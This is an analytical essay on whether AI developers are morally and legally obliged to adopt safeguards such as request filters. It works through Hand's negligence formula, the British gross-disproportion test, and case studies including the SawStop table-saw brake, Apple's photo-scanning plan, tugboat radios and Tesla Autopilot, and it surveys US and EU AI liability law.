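Under the American test, an owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it would cause. Learned Hand, who had also written the 1932 opinion about tugboat radios, set out the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted mooring lines in New York harbour, and a barge broke loose. The barge hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and he could have called for help in time to save it if he had been aboard. Hand concluded that the barge's owner was partly at fault, because it should have kept someone aboard during working hours in daylight.

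Few precautions remove a risk completely, so developers have to compare a precaution's cost with the part of the expected loss it would prevent.

The British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when an unsupported part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. The Board had to keep its roadways secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable", and it argued that supporting all of them would cost too much. The Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out the precaution only if it proves that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer may therefore have to take a precaution even if it costs more than it saves.

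The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in its guidance that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. For harder cases, HSE advises multiplying the benefit by a "disproportion factor" above 1, which should rise with the risk, before comparing it with the cost. HSE has never set a fixed value for this factor. At the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, and 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

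### A worked example

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year. One safeguard costs $5 million a year and reduces the expected loss by 80%, or $8 million a year. The developer is obliged to adopt it under both tests.

A second safeguard costs $6 million and would halve the remaining expected loss of $2 million. Under Hand's formula, the developer doesn't have to adopt it. Under the British test, the developer can go without it only if its cost, six times the benefit, is grossly disproportionate. That would be the case if the threshold is three times the benefit, but not if it is ten times.

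If the yearly chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the first safeguard prevents $0.8 million of it. Hand's formula no longer requires the safeguard, because it costs $5 million. The British test still requires it if the factor is 10, since the cost is 6.25 times the benefit.

| Safeguard | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Owed under Hand's formula | Owed with a factor of 3 | Owed with a factor of 10 |
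|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000 | $8 million | $5 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second, added to the first | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $6 million | No | No | Yes |
| First | 1 in 10,000 | $0.8 million | $5 million | No | No | Yes |
| Second, added to the first | 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 million | $6 million | No | No | No |

The developer has to consider the safeguards one at a time. At the higher risk, the two together cost $11 million and prevent $9 million of expected loss, so they fail Hand's test as a package. A developer that looked only at the package could wrongly conclude that it had no duty to adopt either safeguard.

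### Unknown chances, irreparable losses and other people's risks

The first safeguard breaks even under Hand's formula when the yearly chance of the loss is 1 in 1,600. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely. A developer who thinks 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be right would use the average, about 1 in 1,800, and leave the safeguard out. If it gave the higher figure a 60% chance, it would have to include the safeguard. A company that wants to save money can easily justify such a small adjustment. Hand admitted in a 1949 case that, of his three quantities, only the burden of taking care could ever be estimated in numbers, and often not even that.

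The British test works better under this uncertainty. With a factor of 10, the first safeguard breaks even at 1 in 16,000, so the developer is obliged to adopt it anywhere in the range. The factor keeps the people at risk from losing their protection because of a guess, though the uncertainty remains.

Another objection is that money can't repair some losses. In 1973 Ford compared the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks when vehicles rolled over. The change would have cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. Ford estimated that the change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. Ford valued these at $49.5 million, using the American road safety regulator's figure of $200,000 per death, so the change failed Hand's test. If Ford had valued each death at $1 million, the benefit would have been about $194 million and the change would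 have passed. Any such calculation needs a value for a death, but no payment can compensate the person who dies, so there is reason to demand more than a balance of costs and benefits.

Hand's formula also ignores who pays and who is in danger. A bystander who could prevent an $8 million loss to strangers by spending $5 million of her own money probably has no duty to do so, since a duty of rescue covers only small or moderate sacrifices. But a company that endangers those strangers for profit might owe them the safeguard even if it cost more than $8 million. The formula therefore seems too strict for rescuers and too lenient for companies that put other people at risk. A company may also count only the losses it would have to pay for. If its assets are worth $2 billion, it can't lose more than that, so it would value the first safeguard at only 0.8 × 0.001 × $2 billion = $1.6 million.

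Gross disproportion is the better moral test when a product endangers people who gain nothing from it. The case is weaker when the person who pays for the safeguard is also the person it protects, an argument table saw makers have relied on for two decades.

### The table saw brake

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it. In 1999 Steve Gass invented a way to stop the blade when it touches skin, which he tested on hot dogs and then on his own finger. *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017) describes the mechanism. The saw puts a small voltage on the blade. When a hand touches the blade, the current changes and triggers a brake that jams a piece of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops in under five milliseconds, and the user has a small cut instead of a severed finger.

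He spent several years trying and failing to license the brake to saw makers. He and his colleagues then founded SawStop, which began selling its own saws in 2004. In 2003 they had also petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American regulator on which Adler later served, to require this level of protection on every table saw.

The two sides explain the failed negotiations differently. The Power Tool Institute, the makers' trade association, reports in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that SawStop demanded 8% of the retail price of every saw with the brake, as well as onerous terms unrelated to safety. Commissioner Richard Trumka, in a statement in CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), suspected that makers were afraid to sell a safer saw because people injured by their other saws might then sue. An 8% royalty is a real cost of the brake. Liability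 for the other saws is a poor reason to leave it out, because a maker would be paying for injuries that its own products cause.

Makers also voted against requiring the brake in the industry's voluntary standard. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes the standard, put proposals to a vote in 2015 and 2016, and both failed.

CPSC proposed a rule for table saws in 2017 and revised it in 2023. Under the rule, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into an artificial finger moving towards the blade at one metre per second, but the rule did not prescribe a particular brake. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that blades cause 49,176 medically treated injuries a year, at a total cost of $3.97 billion. Amputations are about 9% of the injuries but 55% of the cost. Pain and suffering, which CPSC valued using jury awards, make up 69%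 of the total cost.

The rule would have cost between $208 million and $401 million a year, and CPSC put the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. That net benefit is probably a little too high, because CPSC assumed that the brake would prevent 90% of the cost of injuries, but its final table seems to count all of it. With the 90% figure, the same calculation gives a net benefit of about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

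CPSC estimates that putting the brake on a bench saw, the small portable kind that makes up most sales, would cost $338 to $1,210 and prevent about $3,150 in injury costs over the saw's life. By those estimates, the brake easily passes Hand's test.

### The industry's case

The industry's best argument is that saws already have a good safeguard. Since 2010 the voluntary standard has required a removable blade guard and a riving knife, a metal plate that helps stop the wood from jerking back at the user. CPSC's own study of injuries in 2017 found that saws without this equipment were about seven times as likely to injure someone. If that is right, the brake is like the second safeguard in the worked example and should get credit only for the injuries that guards don't prevent. CPSC conceded that on this assumption the rule's net benefit could be positive or slightly negative.

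However, CPSC had reasons to doubt the study. Hospital emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries every year from 2010 to 2021, even as saws with the new guards became the majority in use. The people who bought the new saws may have been more careful. Guards also protect only people who leave them on, and some cuts can't be made with a guard in place. In the 2017 study, the guard was off in 22 of the 25 cases involving a saw that came with the new type. The Power Tool Institute replies that old saws stay in use for decades, so the guards' full effect has yet to appear. Even so, a sevenfold improvement should already be visible in the injury figures, though a modest one might not be.

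The institute also cites an outside review that estimated the rule would have a net cost of $388.3 million a year. The review found that CPSC's estimate of injury costs was at least twice the true figure and that CPSC had greatly underestimated the cost of complying. Even with the benefit halved, a brake on a bench saw would prevent nearly $1,580 in injury costs for at most $1,210, so the net cost also depends on the higher compliance costs or on cutting the benefit by more than half.

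Makers and regulators also disagreed about the cost of false alarms. Wet wood can set off the brake, which ruins the blade and uses up a cartridge costing about $100. CPSC estimated that such replacements would cost about $14 a year, while the institute estimated about $36. CPSC wrote that the higher figure could make costs exceed benefits. This is hard to reconcile with its other numbers, since an extra $22 a year comes to only about $190 over the ten-year life of a bench saw.

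Price is a more serious concern. Manufacturers estimated in 2012 that the extra parts would cost only $58 to $74, but they would also have to redesign each model and retool their factories. CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17% to 50%. Some people who could no longer afford a table saw might use something more dangerous, such as a hand-held circular saw clamped upside down. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the US government's advocate for small businesses, warned in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most if not all small manufacturers would leave the market. Seven of the 23 suppliers were small, though the few that gave figures earned only about 1% to 8% of their revenue from table saws.

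Many woodworkers told CPSC that they knew the risk and wanted to decide for themselves. Anyone who wants a brake can buy a SawStop. Adler answered that knowing a blade can cut you is different from knowing how likely it is to, and that many users don't realise the wood can suddenly pull a hand into the blade. He also estimated that the injuries cost other people roughly $1 billion a year through insurance premiums and taxes. Perhaps a better answer is his example of Josh Ward, a high school student who lost two fingers while helping his woodwork teacher, when a saw caught the board he was feeding into it. Ward presumably hadn't chosen the saw, and most employees don't choose theirs either. But for an adult who buys a saw for his own garage, the argument from choice is a serious one.

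### Patents and the end of the rule

Because of patents, the brake may not have been available to other makers. In 2015 Bosch introduced a saw that pulled its blade below the table on contact with skin. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which in January 2017 barred Bosch from importing the saw because it infringed two of SawStop's patents. The companies later reached an agreement, according to ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*, but Bosch never resumed sales. The Power Tool Institute says its members had jointly developed a faster brake with cheaper replacement parts, but that selling it would have meant a patent lawsuit costing each side at least $7 million to $10 million. It also quotes a court filing in which Gass acknowledged that SawStop had declined offers to license its technology in recent years.

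SawStop promised in its petition to charge no more than 8% of a saw's wholesale price. It later promised to license the brake to anyone once a rule took effect. In February 2024, it pledged to make one patent, which opponents had called their main obstacle, free for everyone on the day the rule took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). In *Statement of Commissioners Peter A Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024), the two commissioners were unimpressed by the pledge. SawStop owned more than 100 patents, and in May it had sued Felder, a company whose technology CPSC's staff had named as a possible alternative.

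Peter Feldman became acting chairman of the CPSC in 2025. On 20 August, the agency's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) announced that the CPSC was dropping the proposal along with several others. The withdrawal formally took effect on 29 September. The Federal Register notice (2025) contains no new estimate of costs or benefits, only a statement that the agency no longer intends to issue a final rule. Feldman cited the risk of "a government-sanctioned monopoly" as the reason in *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman*.

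That is a reasonable objection to a legal requirement, but it doesn't show that makers were right to leave out the brake. The makers that could have licensed it in the early 2000s are the hardest to defend. Even if guards were so effective that the brake's costs slightly exceeded its benefits, the costs would not be grossly disproportionate. These makers can still appeal to their customers' freedom to choose, but that argument doesn't cover people like Ward. Bosch has a much better defence, because it built a brake that SawStop stopped it from selling. SawStop is also open to criticism, because it told regulators that every saw should have this protection yet used its patents to keep a rival's version off the market. An inventor may fairly expect to be paid, but SawStop could have made the safeguard available and often chose not to.

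### What AI safeguards cost

AI safeguards can increase the computing a model needs, cause it to refuse harmless requests, and delay its release. Training data filters can remove useful knowledge, and isolating an agent can prevent it from doing its job. A developer may also lose customers to less careful rivals, but that loss would disappear if every developer used the safeguard.

Extra computing is the easiest cost to measure. Anthropic found that its older classifier added 23.7% to computing costs and its newer one added 1%. A developer that spends $500 million a year on running its models would pay about $119 million for the older filter and $5 million for the newer one, which is also the cost of the first safeguard in the worked example. If either filter removed 80% of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss, its expected benefit would be $8 million. The developer would then be obliged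 to adopt the $5 million filter under both tests. The $119 million filter would cost nearly 15 times its benefit, which exceeds even a factor of 10. A developer that rejected such a filter a few years ago may therefore have been right, but it has to reconsider as the price falls.

Wrongful refusals are harder to value and can matter more. Suppose the same developer answers 100 million harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, or about 18 million a year. If each refusal costs the user 10 cents in wasted time, the total is $1.8 million, and the filter still prevents more loss than it causes. If each costs a dollar, the burden rises from $5 million to about $23 million. The filter then fails Hand's test and only narrowly passes the British test with a factor of 3.

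The burden of a filter falls mostly on the users it refuses, who aren't a random sample. A filter for chemical weapons will mostly inconvenience chemists, some of whom may be working on antidotes. The developer can reduce their burden, for instance by giving a less restrictive version to users it has verified work at a real laboratory. A developer that hasn't tried this can't fairly count every wrongful refusal as an unavoidable drawback of the filter.

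Delay does harm mainly because people go without something useful in the meantime. In the earlier example, a medical assistant released without the checker would prevent 200 deaths a year and cause 50. If the checker needed another month of work, waiting for it would lead to about 17 deaths that the assistant could have prevented, and would avoid about 4 caused by its bad advice. A developer could reasonably argue for releasing the assistant at once and adding the checker a month later, although someone who thinks that causing deaths is much worse than failing to prevent them might still disagree. The argument covers only that month, so it doesn't justify a developer that keeps postponing the checker, or one that releases an open-weight model and so can't add the checker later.

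### When the cost is to privacy

Some safeguards are cheap but treat the people they monitor in objectionable ways. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect images of child sexual abuse among the photos people store in iCloud. Before a photo was uploaded, the user's phone would compute a digital fingerprint of it and compare that with fingerprints of images that child protection organisations had already identified. Apple would learn about the matches only once an account had about 30, and a person would then check the images before reporting anyone. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

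Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected less to the expense of Apple's plan than to the risk that a phone able to search for one kind of image could search for others. Two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system warned that governments could easily use it for surveillance and censorship, for example by adding images popular with dissidents to the list of images it searched for. Apple first answered that it would refuse such demands and would use only image fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries. It postponed the plan a month after announcing it and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 Apple defended the decision by arguing that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new vulnerabilities to exploit and could lead to mass surveillance.

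Neither Hand's formula nor gross disproportion works well here, because the privacy of a billion people has no market price and the worst outcome depends on what governments do later. The harm on the other side is also terrible. Children whose abuse was photographed suffer again when people trade the pictures, and they never agreed to bear this for the sake of other people's privacy.

Still, privacy can justify declining a safeguard in a way that saving money usually can't, because the developer is protecting other people from a wrong, not just saving itself an expense. But the threat to privacy has to be real, and it also seems necessary that no less intrusive safeguard would provide much of the same protection. Apple has a good case on the first condition, since governments do press technology companies for access to data. Its case on the second is mixed. It kept a feature that warns children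 about nude images on their own devices without reporting anything to Apple. But most iCloud users haven't turned on the optional encryption that would prevent Apple from reading their photos. For those accounts, Apple could check photos against known abuse images on its own servers, as Google does, without scanning anyone's phone. This would still be a search of private photos, but the objection to scanning phones doesn't rule it out.

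In December 2024 a woman whose abuser had shared images of her sued Apple in California, on behalf of a group that could include 2,680 people. She argues that the abandoned plan is evidence against the company, because Apple had designed a way to find such images and then didn't use it. West Virginia's attorney general brought a similar case in February 2026. Filing a complaint doesn't establish that Apple did wrong, and a federal law shields online services from much of the liability for what their users store and share. Such suits could also give companies a reason not to look for safeguards, if announcing one and then dropping it for good reasons exposes a company to more liability than never designing one.

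## Whether common industry practice sets the standard

A developer that admits a safeguard is proven and affordable can still point out that most of its competitors don't use it. This defense has some appeal because it seems unfair to blame one firm for doing what its whole trade does. American courts have considered it many times, most famously in the case of the tugs without working radios.

### Tugs without radios

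In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for ports to the north, each pulling three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware breakwater, the only shelter on their route. By noon the next day both were in a gale off New Jersey. The last barge behind each tug began to leak and later sank, though the tugs rescued both crews.

According to Coxe (1931), the trial judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, four other tugs had set out at the same time as the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* with similar loads, and all four had already taken shelter at the breakwater. The three of their masters who testified had all heard radio forecasts of strengthening easterly winds. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard none of them. Their radios were their own, not the company's, and neither worked properly; the one on the *Montrose* was home-made.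 The *Montrose*'s master said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts, and the *Hooper*'s master said he quite likely would have.

The tugs' owner replied that it had no duty to supply radios, and no statute required them on tugs like these. Coxe held it liable anyway, and Hand (1932) agreed on appeal in *The Tj Hooper*. An adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it warned crews of dangers they could not otherwise learn about. Tugs especially needed these warnings because heavy barges strung out over half a mile are hard to manoeuvre. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but he denied that an industry can set its own standard. If a precaution is important enough, a firm must take it even if no other firm does. The barges were also in poor condition, so their owner had to bear part of the loss.

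### How common the radios were

Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since only one company supplied them to its tugs. In *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), the legal scholar Richard Epstein found that radios were more common than this suggests, and the trial record supports him. The captain of one of the tugs that took shelter testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had good radios. This was one man's estimate, but he was a witness for the tugs' owner, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Coxe concluded that the use of radio was almost universal, and relied on this when he found that the owner had a duty to supply it.

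If Coxe was right, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had fallen behind other tugs, and no court in this case found a whole trade's practice inadequate. Hand could then have decided against their owner without commenting on trades that lag. His remark may still be correct, but the case is a weaker precedent for it than its fame suggests.

The two judges may also have been describing different practices. Most tugs carried radios, but few tug owners paid for them. The owner could therefore argue that it had followed common practice by not buying radios, and the people who lost their coal could argue that its tugs lacked standard equipment. What most tugs carried seems more relevant, because a working radio protects the cargo no matter who bought it.

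AI developers can also describe their customs selectively. Since several frontier developers screen requests, a company with no filter has fallen behind a common practice. But if the practice is defined as screening with a classifier whose detailed test results are public, the same company can say it is like most of the industry. As with the radios, the test should be whether people have working protection. A company with a good classifier should get credit for following the custom even if the classifier is unpublished, but screening for a few forbidden words shouldn't be enough.

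Hand also argued that if some companies think a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. That doesn't always follow, since companies sometimes adopt useless precautions for show. But the argument was sound for the radios because Hand also knew what a radio cost, what the forecasts had predicted, and that cautious captains had acted on those forecasts that night.

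### What a custom is evidence of

Epstein is one of the main defenders of custom in tort law, but he defends it only within limits. Epstein (2008), in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, argues that a custom deserves respect if it grew out of repeated voluntary dealings between the groups it affects. Such a custom is evidence that the practice is good for them jointly. Suppose barge owners had known for years which tugs had radios but kept hiring cheaper tugs without them. They would have been risking their own barges, so a judge might reasonably infer that the radios weren't worth the price. Epstein adds that a custom should never bind strangers who had no part in forming it and who systematically lose by it.

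The victims of a weapon made with a chatbot's help are strangers in this sense, because they never dealt with the developer and had no chance to ask for a better filter at a higher price. So even on Epstein's view, if developers customarily left the filter out, that would not be evidence that leaving it out is reasonable. The case of users is less clear, because they choose between chatbots. But they can seldom tell which safeguards each one has, and a practice they don't know about can hardly reflect their preferences.

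An industry's adoption of a safeguard is more informative than its omission of one. When several competitors pay for a safeguard that mainly protects third parties, they show that a firm in that business can build and afford it. When they all leave it out, they may have tested it and found it useless, or they may just be saving money at other people's risk. A developer that cites common practice to justify leaving out a safeguard should be able to say which explanation applies. If a rival has published a careful test in which the safeguard failed, the developer's justification is that test, and the number of other firms that omit the safeguard adds little.

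Relying on custom can also discourage better safeguards. *Torts and Innovation*, a 2008 essay by Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein, argues that courts in effect tax innovators and subsidise firms that copy conventional technology, because a firm that departs from the usual practice is more likely to lose in court if someone gets hurt. A developer that replaced the usual filter with a promising new design might have to defend that design in court, whereas a competitor with the old filter could say that it did what everyone does.

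### Why doctors are judged by other doctors

Courts have usually let medical custom define a doctor's duty of care. Pearson's *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases* describes a nearly universal American rule that a doctor is negligent only if she lacks or fails to use the skill and care common among reputable, average doctors of the same school of practice. Under this rule, following custom protects a doctor from being found negligent, though it does not protect a shipowner.

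Judges have some reason to defer to medical custom. They can understand what a radio does, but they may have no good way to decide whether a surgeon should have operated. Doctors are also supposed to put their patients first, so their customs should reflect patients' interests better than a shipping company's customs reflect the interests of its coal customers.

The Supreme Court of Washington State made an exception in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors since 1959, and for several years she had complained of irritation, which they blamed on her contact lenses. In 1968 one of them measured the pressure in her eyes and found that she had glaucoma. By then, at 32, she had lost most of her field of vision. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 people that age had the disease.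 The court quoted Hand's opinion about the tugs and held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless and glaucoma does irreversible damage.

The court probably overstated the test's value. If each test cost $5, finding one case among patients under 40 would have cost 25,000 × $5 = $125,000. That might still be a fair price for someone's sight. But if the test wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people, doctors would also have had to investigate about 250 false alarms for each real case. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on screening, found too little evidence to say whether screening for glaucoma does more good than harm, even in people over 40. Helling had a stronger claim than a healthy person seeking screening, since she kept coming back with eye trouble. The court could have relied on that without suggesting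 that every young patient needs the test.

Washington's legislature passed a law in 1975 to restore the usual rule. In 1979 the state's supreme court decided that the law's wording had left *Helling* intact, but courts elsewhere have seldom followed *Helling*. A survey published in 1981 by the law professor Jerry Wiley suggested that many eye doctors in Washington were already testing younger patients before the case. The best-known medical exception therefore shares a weakness with the best-known shipping case, since the court in each may have misjudged the custom.

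American law has since moved somewhat towards the court's position. Several states now judge doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do, and in 2024 the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, approved a summary of malpractice law that gives custom less authority. The Infected Blood Inquiry's criticism of "clinical freedom" is a reason to welcome this change.

An AI developer can't claim the deference that doctors get merely because its work is difficult. That deference depends on a profession with duties to its patients, and AI development, as Mittelstadt objected, had no equivalent. *Helling* is still a warning to anyone who would override the industry's judgment, because a safeguard that is cheap to use each time can be a poor choice if the danger is very rare and false alarms are common.

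### When competitors already have the safeguard

A firm's legal position is weaker if it lacks a protection that its competitors use. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a New York tenant sued his landlord after a bathroom enclosure made of ordinary glass broke and cut him. The court's opinion, extracted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, describes evidence that shatterproof glass had been commonly used for this purpose since at least the early 1950s, more than twenty years before the accident. The court accepted that such a custom can help prove negligence, but a jury must still decide whether the custom is reasonable.

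Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In May 2016 a driver using it in Florida died when his car hit a truck crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't give carmakers orders. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers stop drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems weren't designed for, and find better ways to detect whether a driver is paying attention. In 2020 the board said that the other five had replied but Tesla had not.

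At the time, Tesla judged a driver's attention mainly by whether their hands moved the steering wheel. General Motors had launched a system in 2017 that watched the driver's eyes with a camera and worked only on highways the company had mapped. General Motors was therefore already selling both recommended safeguards on the evening of 25 April 2019, when George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

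On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. It put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

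Tesla's best argument was that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and he admitted that he was responsible for watching the road. A system limited to mapped highways would not have been steering on that road, but McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. The plaintiffs answered that he reached for it because he trusted Autopilot to look after the car. If so, he might have kept his eyes on the road if Autopilot had been unavailable there, or looked back up if an alarm had sounded.

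Weak safeguards were common across the industry, though Tesla stood out for where it let drivers use its system. In 2024 the American road safety regulator called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that worked in so many places. That same year, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated driving systems. It found 11 of them poor, including Tesla's, and rated only one better than marginal.

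Competitors' practice matters to Tesla's moral position mainly because it removes excuses. By 2019 the company couldn't plausibly say that nobody knew of the danger or that nobody could build a camera that watches the driver. It also couldn't say that Benavides and Angulo had accepted the risk in exchange for a more convenient car, because they weren't its customers.

### What American tort law asks of AI developers

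Under American law, AI developers are liable for carelessness even without a statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law already imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, and that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger. In one of the paper's examples, which the Hugging Face breach made less hypothetical, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines.

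Legal scholars differ slightly on the effect of ignoring a safety custom. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it strong evidence of negligence. *Torts and Innovation* goes further and says that courts presume negligence unless the firm can rebut it. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported court decisions and found that breaking a standard was rarely enough by itself to make a firm liable, and that following one almost never settled the matter in the firm's favour. This fits what Hand said about the radios. Their general finding is probably more reliable than any precise count would be, because their sample was fairly small and they used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article.

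Hurwitz and Lu also expect courts to give AI standards less authority than older engineering standards. Organisations usually write technical standards after years of accidents and experience, but they are writing AI standards with little of either. A court will probably use an AI standard to judge whether a safeguard was feasible or to test expert testimony, but it will still decide for itself whether the developer was careful.

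Product liability law addresses safeguards more directly. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a product's design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. For the company in the opening case, the alternative design is the same model with the filter switched on. The alternative need not be on the market, so an injured person could rely on a tested prototype that no competitor sells. Some states instead use a test based on how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be.

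It is not yet clear how often courts will treat a chatbot as a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that software usually did not count as a product unless it was part of a physical object. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the design was defective.

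### European law and the "state of the art"

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons. Apart from a few specific rules, such as those on marking AI-generated content, it doesn't specify which safeguards they must use. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, although it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. When the code came out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

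The code calls for signatories to have state-of-the-art safety frameworks, and defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means what providers of such models accept as the best way to deal with systemic risks. So a signatory can't defend its framework just by showing that its competitors have similar ones. The code lists filtering training data and screening requests and answers as examples of safeguards, but companies can choose others that are appropriate to the risk and can withstand deliberate attacks. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

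The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people injured by defective products, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the maker controlled the product, though countries may restrict this defence.

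The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, regardless of what the maker or its competitors knew. The defence concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so it does little to protect a developer that knew about a danger and left out a published safeguard against it. A developer that hosts its own model controls it for years, so it can lose the defence after release, as soon as researchers discover the problem.

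### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they take account of recognised standards and industry best practice. They must follow their own frameworks and publish reports on new models. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require a framework to include a weapons filter.

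New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a duty of care, although it named no particular safeguard. The governor signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act largely follows California's law, which makes developers publish a framework and keep to it, but it is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours.

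Under SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, state-licensed private organisations would check AI developers' safety practices and certify developers that met their standards. Certification was voluntary, but the bill as introduced would have helped certified developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

Epstein's defence of custom helps explain why someone might want certification. He praises a set of copyright guidelines for classrooms because they specify how many words a teacher may copy, so universities don't have to make a legal judgment about every extract. A certified developer would similarly know whether it had met the legal standard. But the universities and publishers that used those guidelines had interests on both sides of the bargain, whereas the people a model might injure would not be paying the certifiers.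 If developers could choose among competing certifiers, they would also have a reason to choose a lenient one.

| Law or proposal | Status | Does it require particular safeguards? | Does it require disclosure? | Does it protect those who follow a standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence and product liability | In force, with little case law on general-purpose AI | No, but a court can find afterwards that one was missing | Warnings about some dangers | Following a standard is evidence of care, seldom conclusive |
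| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the code is voluntary | It requires developers to reduce systemic risks but mostly lets them choose how | Yes | Signatories can use the code to show compliance, though not conclusively |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No, but makers must pay for injuries that defects cause | Only of evidence in a lawsuit | No, but there is a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered |
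| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, beyond those a developer promises | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, beyond those a developer promises | Yes | No |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Bill introduced in 2025 | Only for developers that seek certification | To the certifier | Yes |

### From legal duty to moral duty

A developer can comply with the law and still do wrong. In California, the company in the opening case could probably leave out its weapons filter legally, as long as its framework accurately described its practices and didn't promise a filter. Legislators may require only disclosure partly because they don't know which safeguards work and expect any list to be out of date within a year. Engineers who have built a filter and measured what it blocks know whether it works, so the company can't treat the lack of a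 legal requirement as permission to leave it out.

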